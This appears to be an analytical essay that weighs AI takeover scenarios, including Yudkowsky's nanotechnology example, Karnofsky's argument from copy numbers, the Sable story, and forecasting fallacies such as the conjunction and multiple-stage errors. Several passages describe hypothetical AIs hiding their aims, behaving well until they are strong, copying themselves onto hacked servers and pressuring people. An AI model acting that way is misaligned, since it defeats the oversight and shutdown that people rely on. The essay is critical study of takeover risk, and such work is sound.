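"Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" also contains an early version of Yudkowsky's best-known scenario. He imagines an AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person. Human factories and laboratories would be too slow for it, so it would first look for what he calls rapid infrastructure, a way to change the physical world quickly and on a large scale. His candidate is molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule, including more machines. The AI would get people to make the first crude machines, which would then build better ones. In his scenario, the whole process takes about a week.

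Yudkowsky made the lower-bound argument, without calling it that, when he stressed that this was only what he could think of. He wrote that perhaps he would have found a better way with a week to think at a million times human speed, which is equivalent to more than 19,000 years. If something blocked one path, the AI would choose another.

He also gave a different reason to imagine an AI with enormous powers, calling absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption". He argued that if an AI would hurt people once it had magic, its design is wrong, whether or not it ever gets magic. Used this way, the example tests a design, so it doesn't need to be feasible and gives no information about what a real AI could do.

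By 2022 Yudkowsky was using the nanotechnology example to support a claim about real AIs. His post "AGI Ruin" lists reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities or better, to kill everyone. In its second point, he says that a sufficiently powerful AI with almost any means of affecting the world would have little difficulty becoming independent of human infrastructure and then overpowering people. He calls the nanotechnology scenario his "lower-bound model" of how such an AI would kill everyone "if it didn't want to not do that". The last clause sets aside the AI's motives, which he discusses in the rest of the post.

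Yudkowsky says he chose nanotechnology because researchers had analysed in some detail what it could achieve at a minimum. His scenario involves two lower bounds that are easily confused. The first is that physics allows machines at least this capable. The second is that an AI starting from a computer could get such machines built before anyone stopped it. The second doesn't follow from the first, since a reader could accept everything Yudkowsky believes about the machines and still think that building them would take decades and a large, visible industry.

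Yudkowsky says critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes into which proteins fold without a computer the size of a planet. He says he has heard this objection less since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts those shapes. Its success gives good reason to distrust claims that no amount of intelligence could solve a given problem. But predicting the shapes of natural proteins falls far short of designing a machine that can copy itself, so most of the plan has yet to be shown to work.

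### Could anyone build the machines?

Yudkowsky relies on an analysis that began with the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "molecular assemblers", devices that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis at MIT, described a desktop factory of such devices.

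In Drexler's factory, tiny conveyors and arms would bring molecules together under a computer's control, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules float in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide. This control should prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping apart molecules that aren't supposed to meet. Drexler calculated that, with well-chosen molecules, each device could carry out about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1. Moving parts that are a million times smaller can repeat their motions a million times as often, so the factory could produce far more for its weight than any existing one, and its products could include more factories.

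Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought such assemblers were physically impossible. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between him and Drexler in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley had earlier objected that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers, and that his assemblers would work without them, like the enzymes that drive reactions in living cells.

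Smalley then asked what sort of enzyme Drexler had in mind. He argued that the enzymes we know need water, and that biology can't make steel, copper or crystals of silicon. If the assembler worked without water, it would depend on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that his factories contained no enzymes, and that precise positioning would do what water does in a cell. Smalley wrote back that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want, and that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

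Drexler and Smalley's main disagreement was over the length of that list, and their letters did not settle it. Drexler had calculations but no working device, while Smalley had long experience of how molecules behave but could not prove that the right reactions didn't exist. In a letter the following year, Drexler said that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs water. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, reproduces the letter in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004). The New Atlantis (2004), a journal on technology and society, likewise reported that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. That counts against calling the idea impossible, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could build the factory, because critics can fail to refute a design that doesn't work.

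Drexler's factory also differs from the machines in Yudkowsky's example. Drexler told Smalley that his factories involved "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The factories would sit on a desk, with a supply of materials and power. Yudkowsky's machines have to copy themselves out in the open, finding their own energy and raw materials. A working desktop factory might be able to make such machines, but somebody would still have to design them.

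The most detailed test of Yudkowsky's example is *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The title comes from Yudkowsky's name for his machines, "diamondoid bacteria". Diamondoids are small, very stiff carbon cages that Drexler's followers considered a promising building material. Titotal looked at what happened when researchers tried to build Drexler's factory. A group called the Nanofactory Collaboration formed in the early 2000s and planned to finish three of its four steps by 2023 and have commercial factories by 2030. *What is a Nanofactory?*, a page on the group's website, still describes the factory as "proposed".

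As far as titotal could tell, all of the group's listed publications were theoretical. In one, the researchers simulated a tiny tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool had trouble releasing the atoms, because it took less energy for them to come away with the tool than to stay on the surface. The better of two designs failed in four simulations out of five, and the other failed every time. A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation had worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

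Only one team tried experiments, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had joined the project after criticising Drexler's plans. It gave up on diamond after ten months, having never placed an atom on it. The researchers couldn't get a clear enough image of the surface to see whether an attempt had worked. The team switched to silicon, where it flipped a tiny switch by pushing it with a tool.

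Titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. AI would speed up some calculations, but the equations are too hard to solve exactly, so someone would still have to run experiments, order parts, prepare samples and find out what went wrong. An AI that tried to build the machines would probably be caught. These conclusions cover roughly the next decade and assume no intelligence explosion (rapid, runaway growth in AI's abilities).

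Several readers objected that the last assumption leaves out the AI that Yudkowsky was talking about. The objection is partly fair, because what human researchers have managed only loosely limits what a superintelligence could do. But the estimate is still useful for working out how much faster the AI would have to be. To do 60 years of research in five years, it would have to work 12 times as fast as people do now. To do it in Yudkowsky's week, it would have to work about 3,000 times as fast, experiments included. Working 12 times as fast is easy enough to imagine, but working 3,000 times as fast requires nearly all of the work to be thinking, with very little waiting for physical processes.

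Other replies changed the example to heavily modified living cells, which some readers thought might be dangerous enough. These readers took "diamondoid bacteria" as a vivid name for anything that combined the methods of biology and engineering. Defenders of the original version argue that biology is a poor guide, because weak forces hold much of a cell together and a designed machine could be far stronger. Critics answer that enzymes work because they are flexible, and that diamond's stiffness is one reason it has been so hard to use. Another post, *Grey goo is unlikely*, revives Smalley's point that such a machine would need something very much like an enzyme.

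This evidence leaves the physical bound uncertain, and the bound on what an AI could do even more uncertain. The plan may still be possible, but a lower bound requires evidence that it works, so the unresolved dispute weakens Yudkowsky's example more than it weakens the critics' objections.

### What remains if the example fails

If nobody could build the machines and Yudkowsky offered no other plan, the lower-bound argument would give no bound. His conclusion might still be true, since AI could win in a way that no human had described. But its only remaining support would be general arguments about intelligence, which readers had before they saw the plan.

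Readers of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* disagreed about how much the failure of an example should lower confidence in the prediction it supports. One gave the analogy of a passenger who says that her ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, she says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. This reader thought that she may be right, but that the others should trust her prediction somewhat less. Another reader thought that the analogy misdescribed the argument, which was a warning about a clever saboteur. The boilers were only an answer to people who kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. On this view, finding that the boilers were safe would hardly matter, because a clever saboteur has other options.

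Probability theory can show what they disagreed about. Suppose a reader starts out 60% confident that an AI of a certain ability could defeat humanity. If it couldn't, every example of how it might do so is bound to fail. If it could, a given example might still fail, with some probability f. After learning that the example has failed, the reader's confidence should be:

0.6f ÷ (0.6f + 0.4)

If the example was one of a great many possible routes and nobody had much reason to pick it, f might be 95%, and confidence would fall only from 60% to 59%. If f is 70%, confidence falls to 51%. If people who had thought hard about it chose the example as their clearest case, f might be 30%, and confidence would fall to 31%. Confidence always falls unless f is 100%, which would mean that the example was never expected to work.

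How much a failed example should lower a reader's confidence depends on how the author chose it. Yudkowsky said that he used nanotechnology because the analysis behind it was unusually detailed, and that the results were enough to support his point. A reader who accepted those reasons should have expected the example to hold up, and should lose more confidence if it doesn't. A reader who always thought of it as one idea among hundreds gained very little confidence from it, and loses very little if it fails.

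### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, argues that AIs could defeat humanity without superintelligence or an extraordinary invention such as nanotechnology, provided there were enough of them. He assumes AIs that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He also assumes, explicitly for the sake of argument, that they all cooperate to overthrow humanity. Like Yudkowsky's model, the essay is about AIs' abilities, not their motives.

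Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, and the essay's central estimate depends on this difference. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needed for AI able to transform the economy. He assumes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years, or it could run about 300 million copies for a year.

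That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at five billion. The AIs would probably do more work than the same number of people, because a copy that never stops works more than four times the hours of a full-time employee. The AIs could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky thinks their population could soon reach billions.

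The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing it takes to train the AI and to run each copy. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth as much computing as the report's central estimate. With that central estimate and the same training run, there would be 30 million copies. With his figure for running and a thousandth as much computing for training, there would be about 300,000, roughly the number of Agent-4 copies in *AI 2027*. Karnofsky chose his figures to fit an early arrival, around 2036, and says that the report's central assumptions would have given a larger population, because they make training take even more computing relative to running. At 2021 prices, about a dollar for 10^17 operations, his training run would cost $10 trillion, so computing would have to become much cheaper for anyone to pay for it.

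Even a large population of AIs could be easy to switch off, so Karnofsky thinks they would need a "headquarters" where they could run computers and build equipment without people being able to shut them down. They might persuade or threaten people into buying property for them, or do their own work on a company's servers while appearing to work for the company. Until then, they would mostly behave well, much as revolutionaries avoid rising up before they have a chance of winning. Even if people kept the number of AIs small, a single one might hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, earn money and expand from there.

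As a lower bound, this plan is easier to defend than Yudkowsky's in one respect, because each AI does only things that skilled people already do, so nobody has to guess what a superintelligence could invent. Its weak points are that hundreds of millions of copies have to coordinate undetected and reach safety before people react. One commenter pointed out that people would have unusually good reason to unite, since a takeover would be bad for almost all of them, though he admitted that humanity often fails to cooperate on global problems. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, because civil wars also tend to come with warnings and still break out quickly.

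A critique published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 argued that Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Cotra had all neglected practical obstacles. More researchers may not mean faster science, since the number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years without any clear acceleration in progress. New technology also needs factories, materials and repeated testing. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years from first design to large-scale production. Controlling people takes more than bribes and threats, because governments can freeze an AI's money and a human frontman might turn on it.

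The point about articles is a useful warning against assuming that progress grows in proportion to the number of workers. If a hundred times as many papers have not obviously sped up progress, 300 million AI researchers might speed it up much less than one would expect from their number. But the critique's figures come from human institutions, and one reply argued that they are weak evidence about a society that thinks and communicates many times faster. It compared a superintelligence to speedrunners, who finish video games far faster than good players do, without cheating, because they already know exactly what to do. It added that AI needs only one powerful technology for which thinking can largely replace experiment. Its guess was that getting from human-level AI to swarms of tiny machines would take between a day and five years. The critique's doubts about how an AI would ever learn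 to influence people are harder to sustain. The reply's answer was that AIs would learn from reading the internet and from talking with millions of users.

These obstacles are a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's plan than for Karnofsky's. A plan that needs new weapons within a week fails if they take ten years to develop. A population of AIs that people depend on and are still paying to expand might be able to wait. Karnofsky doesn't say how long his takeover would last, and his argument doesn't require it to be quick. But people would have to keep running the AIs in the meantime, so a slow takeover would give them more chances to notice what was happening and stop running them.

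If the nanotechnology example fails, Karnofsky's plan can still support the claim that AI could defeat humanity, but not the more frightening parts of Yudkowsky's version. In that version, one AI starts with almost nothing and wins, and everyone dies before anyone knows there is a conflict. A writer who defends the general claim with Karnofsky's plan should not also assume the speed and secrecy of Yudkowsky's.

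### Whether reality would be faster than the story

Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately made Sable's expansion slower than they thought it could be. On their book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* describes a faster version in which the company simply tells Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Sable might then easily become superintelligent, and the story could skip most of the middle. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this version entirely plausible, but they thought readers would find such a sudden change less believable. They also wanted room to show how many options an escaped AI would have.

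This argument resembles the first, but it concerns how long a takeover would take rather than whether it would succeed. If W works and takes two years, then the fastest plan that works takes two years or less. The premises are the same, and the first is again the hardest to establish. If the author shortens a necessary step, such as building a factory, the story doesn't set an upper limit on how long a takeover would take. A real takeover could be slower, even if every event in the story is possible.

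Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim with surprises from history. The world learned of the atomic bomb on the day the Americans dropped one on Hiroshima. In 2021 experts were saying that AI wouldn't master human language soon, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. These examples show that a technology can reach the public suddenly, but not that it can be built quickly. The US government spent years building the bomb in secret, with an enormous industrial effort, and ChatGPT followed several earlier models of the same kind. An AI takeover might likewise surprise almost everyone after years of preparation. The same events would then look slow in a scenario that follows the AI from the inside and very fast in a newspaper account.

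An AI might also have no reason to hurry. Suppose that one plan takes a month and succeeds 60% of the time, while another takes five years and succeeds 95% of the time. An AI that cares mainly about winning, and doesn't expect to be replaced or discovered in the meantime, would choose the second. This is consistent with the lower-bound argument, since the AI's best plan is better than the fast one, but it takes 60 times as long. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 makes a similar choice when it leaves people alive until its factories can run without them. An AI that expected its developer to retrain it next month would have much more reason to act quickly, even at worse odds.

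## Why an exact path is improbable and whether the outcome can still be predicted

Suppose a takeover story has twenty steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all twenty happen is 0.8^20, or about 1%. Even if each step were 95% likely, the chance would be only 36%. The probability of any scenario is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the earlier ones, so adding a detail can lower the total or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A plan can therefore support a lower bound on what an AI could do even if an AI is very unlikely to follow that plan.

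Most people accept this arithmetic when they see it. They tend to forget it when they read a good story.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) coined the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. In their best-known experiment, 142 students at the University of British Columbia read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

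To test whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, the researchers asked another 119 people to rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gave them no reason to read it that way. Of these, 82% still rated the longer statement higher. In a further group, 56% picked the longer statement when asked which they would bet on to win $10. Training helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake.

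Linda's description makes people think of a feminist. In a story about the future, the added detail is more often a cause, which can also make the story seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., chosen at random from the participants in a health survey. Of these students, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age was given for a different man, and so no longer helped explain the heart attack, the share fell to 29%.

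Their forecasting experiments come closest to the case of a takeover scenario. In April 1982, they asked 245 students about disasters and other events in the following year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of a California earthquake that would cause such a flood. The average was 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by an earthquake. (These are geometric means, which very high answers affect less than they affect an ordinary average.)

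That July, the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that relations would be suspended and Russia would also invade Poland. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. Forecasters also put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%.

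Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may have reminded people of a real way for relations to break down that the group given the shorter question had overlooked. If so, that group's average of 0.14% was too low. The experiment shows only that the two averages can't both be right. Similarly, a takeover story might make a reader too worried, or it might correct a reader who had overlooked a way AI could gain control, and the reader's new confidence would feel the same in either case.

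Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to judge probabilities. People are drawn to coherent detail. They also tend to judge an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, as more likely than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A takeover story is usually about a plan that succeeds. The plan could fail in many ways, such as an accountant becoming suspicious or a shipment arriving faulty, but each is improbable, so readers will probably underrate the overall chance of failure.

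Eliezer Yudkowsky used the Istanbul experiment to criticise other people's predictions long before he co-wrote the Sable story. His essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that extra assumptions can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable, and invites readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds.

Imagining several futures instead of one doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. Consultants recommend scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock tried them on political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts worked through possible futures for the Japanese economy and ways Canada might break up. The probabilities they gave to the different outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's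 probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. They also raised their estimates for things that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

Tetlock divides experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. Foxes generally forecast better, but the exercise reduced accuracy most among foxes who specialised in the topic, because they took every new possibility seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed the odd ones.

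The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because Canada stayed together and any method that made dramatic change seem more likely would have done badly. The same exercise might have helped experts on the Soviet Union in 1988. But probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happened to Canada. An expert could scale them all down to total 100%, which would turn a 30% estimate into 19%, though this would be correct only if the exercise had inflated every outcome in the same proportion. Tetlock's result suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares's ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, even if the extra stories contained no new evidence.

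### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares call questions about the exact path "hard calls" and compare predicting the order of technical breakthroughs to predicting the exact weather a month ahead. The website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes an "easy call" as an aspect of the future that is predictable because almost all paths lead to the same outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares think the result of building superintelligence is an easy call.

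The site describes three other ways such a story could start, which have little in common but lead to the same ending. Researchers might find a breakthrough in long-term memory or in learning from less data, and produce AI far more capable than any before it. Or progress might stall for years, until somebody finds a better algorithm after most people have stopped paying attention. Or there might never be a breakthrough. AI would spread gradually through the economy, people would patch its faults as they appeared, and things would be mostly fine until, on some ordinary day, AIs could cut people out by working together.

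Yudkowsky has often used chess to explain how an ending can be more predictable than the events that lead to it. Suppose a good amateur plays Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. A spectator with a 50% chance of guessing each of the program's moves would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing 40 in a row, but could still be almost certain that Stockfish would win. Predicting the win depends on knowing how strong the program is, while anyone who could predict all of its moves could play as well as it does.

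The example shows that an outcome can be predictable when the path is not. Whether AI takeover is such an outcome depends on how similar it is to a game of chess. Chess ratings are based on very large numbers of games. Under the usual formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 points above about 99%. No such record exists for contests between humanity and a superintelligence, so nobody can calculate the likely result in the same way.

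Both sides in chess also start with equal forces and try to win. If the amateur started with several extra pieces, or could switch the program off when the game went badly, the ratings would be a much poorer guide to who would win. People start with all the factories, power stations and chips, and an AI might not be trying to take over at all. A superintelligence might be so much stronger that people would lose anyway, but the chess example simply assumes an advantage that large.

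### Many routes and one shared condition

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the existence of many paths can matter. Suppose a takeover has five stages, such as avoiding detection, getting money, gaining political influence, building factories and removing people from control. If an AI has n independent routes through each stage, and each route works with probability p, then:

P(takeover) = [1 − (1 − p)^n]^5

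The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one route works at a given stage. "Independent" means that the failure of one route doesn't change the chance that the others will work.

| Illustrative assumption | Chance of getting through one stage | Chance of getting through all five |
|---|---|---|
| One route per stage, which works 30% of the time | 30% | 0.24% |
| Five independent routes per stage, each 30% | 83% | 40% |
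| Five routes per stage, each 5% | 23% | 0.06% |
| Five routes per stage, each 55% | 98% | 91% |

Takeover is very unlikely if each of the five stages has only one route. If each stage has five routes, the probability of takeover rises to 40%, although any one complete path is as improbable as before. This is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they say that the ending can be likely even when a particular story is not, and the calculation supports their claim.

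But routes are rarely independent. Suppose they all depend on a condition that is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable to the AI. Each route works 55% of the time if the condition is favourable and 5% of the time if it is unfavourable. Each route still works 30% of the time on average, and the chance of takeover is the average of 91% and 0.06%, or about 46%. That is close to the 40% for independent routes, but takeover is now either very likely or nearly impossible, depending on the condition.

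Having ten routes per stage instead of five would raise the overall chance of takeover only from 46% to about 50%, the average of 99.8% if the condition favours the AI and 1% if it doesn't. Changing the probability of the condition would matter far more. If there were only a 10% chance that it favoured the AI, the chance of takeover with five routes would fall to 9%. Someone estimating the chance of takeover would therefore learn more from studying the condition than from reading a story about a new route.

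Several conditions could affect every route to takeover at once. If people had software that could reliably recognise a scheming AI, they might catch the AI whether it was hacking, persuading people or earning money. If an AI were far better than people at every kind of planning, all its routes would become easier. And if AIs turned out to have roughly the goals their developers intended, no AI would be looking for a route.

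If routes share a condition, the failure of one is also evidence about the others. In the example, a route fails 95% of the time if the condition is unfavourable and 45% of the time if it is favourable. Seeing one route fail should therefore lower the probability of the favourable condition from 50% to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.95), or about 32%. The reply that an AI "would just try something else" is complete only if the first route failed for a reason that doesn't affect the others.

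### Whether the paths do converge

Reading more takeover stories can't establish what share of all possible futures ends in takeover, because the stories aren't a random sample of those futures. Similarly, reading a hundred accounts of shipwrecks doesn't show how often ships sink, because those accounts leave out the safe voyages.

On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares encourage unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story of their own. In their experience, optimistic stories tend to make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Inviting such stories is a better test than collecting more examples because it can turn up exceptions. But someone has to decide what is unrealistic, and the site refers readers to the book's earlier chapters for that. A reader who doubts those chapters will accept happy endings that Yudkowsky and Soares would reject.

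*AI 2027* involved a similar attempt. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the team spent a while trying to write a good ending for a world in which a pause of two or three months isn't long enough to make AI safe, but they had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic because the necessary geopolitical assumptions were so hard to make. In the published slowdown ending, a short pause is enough, and Lifland agreed that people get luckier than they should. The team's struggle to find a realistic way out, even though they were looking for one, is some evidence that the paths converge.

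The published scenario is also evidence against convergence. People lose control in one ending and keep it in the other, depending on the committee's vote on Agent-4. If a single vote can change the ending, the ending was still hard to predict on the day of the vote. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a few months would not be nearly enough to align a superintelligence, so both versions should end the same way. That may be right, but it depends on how difficult alignment is, which stories cannot establish.

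In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) raises three open questions: how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. On whether the AI would succeed, he observes that every obstacle Sable overcomes is also a point where somebody could have stopped it. Researchers could have been more cautious when Sable began thinking in a language they couldn't interpret. Better security at the company might have prevented the theft of Sable's weights, and better security at biological laboratories might have prevented the plague.

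Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that Sable would then have used other routes. This is a fair reply for any one obstacle, but it is weaker against a change that makes many obstacles harder at once. Kraus thinks the story overlooks the most obvious such change, which is the world's reaction to very capable AI. In the story, Sable can solve the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically. No country has meaningful rules on AI. Intelligence agencies that notice Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers every time, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus considers these assumptions unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable.

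Kraus expects that the years before superintelligence could bring job losses, deepfake scams, autonomous weapons and perhaps bioterrorism, all of which might alarm people enough to demand action. The authors reply on their website that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. Kraus says that such a sweeping claim would need a book of its own. How people respond to early accidents is a good example of a condition that different paths share, because it would affect almost every route open to a later AI. Kraus thinks the evidence is too thin to justify Yudkowsky's confidence, and equally too thin for sceptics to conclude that the danger is small.

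In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander questions how Sable becomes dangerous in the first place. He doesn't find it especially implausible that Sable gets smarter the more chips it runs on, but he calls this an extra assumption that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't justified, and says the scenario depends heavily on it. The assumption lets a single AI go from safe to dangerous at one particular moment, whereas otherwise many AIs might improve over several years, and developers could catch some of them misbehaving while they were still weak. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is likely, Alexander writes, it is their main disagreement with everyone else, and they should spend more time defending it. If they don't, he can't see why they included it, except to favour their conclusion.

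Alexander worked on *AI 2027*, in which progress is more gradual, so he is comparing the Sable story with his own. There is also some reason to think that Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider the jump essential, since their list of alternative openings includes one with no breakthrough at all. But a gradual version would have to assume instead that people would have years to study misbehaving AIs and would waste them. Alexander believes that Yudkowsky and Soares expect this. If so, their prediction depends on a judgement about human competence that the Sable story doesn't test, because everything in it happens too fast.

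Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% and guesses that the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work would put it at 95% to 99%. He doesn't deny that an AI would have many ways to win. People who agree about the number of routes can still give such different estimates if they disagree about what the routes have in common.

### Carlsmith's estimate and the multiple-stage fallacy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate the risk without describing a specific scenario. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI that makes and follows plans, understands its own situation well enough to plan realistically, and is better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy.

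| Premise, shortened | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build AI that doesn't seek power in unintended ways than AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
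| Some of this AI will seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, but Carlsmith didn't treat it as precise. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He later raised that estimate to more than 10%.

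Yudkowsky calls one way such estimates can go wrong the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability because high ones feel overconfident, multiplies them and gets a very small number. Often they also forget that the event can happen without passing through every stage, or that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. In 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. With a 50% chance at each, Trump's overall chance came to about 2%. Trump won, which could have happened even if the 2% was right. But a candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than 50%.

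Small errors in the premises also compound when they all point the same way. Carlsmith's six premises have an average probability of about 61% (again a geometric mean). If the average were 80%, the result would be 26%, and at 90% it would be 53%. Most people can't reliably tell a 61% premise from an 80% one, which helps explain why his range was so wide.

Carlsmith's estimate avoids the worst form of the mistake because his premises don't describe a particular route. The fifth, for example, is true however the AI gains power, so the many-paths argument doesn't raise its probability. He also asked for each probability on the assumption that the previous premises were true, as the product rule requires. But it is doubtful whether anyone can really imagine the world in which those premises are true. If AI had already done enormous damage by seeking power, people would be alarmed, which would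 make the fifth premise less likely. But they would also have just failed to control their AI, which would make it more likely that they would fail again. Someone who considers only one of these effects will choose a probability that is too low or too high.

The number of stages can affect the answer, though it shouldn't. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers nearly the same argument with a different list of claims. For instance, it lists as a separate precondition that some AIs know whether they are in training or in use. Giving each extra item a cautious 70% would lower the total just because the list was longer. Carlsmith shared this worry, so he restated his argument in three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted that the check was weak because he had become used to thinking in terms of six.

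Pessimists can make the same mistake in reverse. Suppose someone lists six things that must all go right for people to keep control and gives each a 60% chance. Multiplying these gives people about a 5% chance of keeping control, which makes the chance of AI takeover about 95%. An optimist who lists six things that must all go wrong for AI to take over, also at 60% each, gets about a 5% chance of takeover. The two estimates differ because of how the lists are set up, not because either person has learned something about AI. When an estimate comes mostly from the format, it makes sense to look for routes the list leaves out and for conditions that link its items.

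Alexander answers a similar objection on Astral Codex Ten, which holds that superhuman AI will take a long time to arrive, then to spread through the economy, and then to become more powerful than people, so the danger may be a century away. He accepts that this argument is reasonable, but he thinks it is hard to choose probabilities that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the worst outcome in the next decade. He doesn't show the calculation, and Carlsmith's original 5% covered the period to 2070, so a lower number is clearly possible. He is still right that multiplying uncertain stages usually gives a small number rather than zero, and that a 5% chance of human extinction would be a good reason to act.

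### The likeliest steps and the likeliest whole

A writer might try to produce the most probable story by asking, again and again, what is most likely to happen next. The result may not be a probable story, or even the most probable one available. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI companies continue to compete and a 40% chance that the government merges them. If they compete, three companies are equally likely to win, so each of those stories has a 20% chance. If the government merges them, it is 90% likely to create a single national project, so that story has a 36% chance. The writer who always picks the likelier next event chooses competition and ends up with a 20% story. (These numbers are invented, as are the others below.)

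The result also depends on how finely the writer divides the possibilities. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of having the goals its developers intended and a 7% chance of having each of ten other goals. A writer who picks the most likely of the eleven will write about a well-behaved AI. A writer who first asks whether the AI is misaligned will find that it probably is, with a 70% chance, and then have to pick one of the 7% goals. The second story gives a better picture of what to expect, though its details are less likely. *AI 2027* roughly follows the second approach.

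Rare events are the most obvious omission when a scenario always follows the most likely next step. Lifland's 3%-a-month event has only a 33% chance (0.97^36) of never happening in three years. Yet the history in which it never happens is by far the most probable single history. A history in which it happens only in one particular month, such as the fourteenth, has about a 1% chance. But there are 36 such histories, one for each month, and together they have a 37% chance. "It happens exactly once" is therefore a better prediction than "it never happens", even though each specific version of it looks far-fetched.

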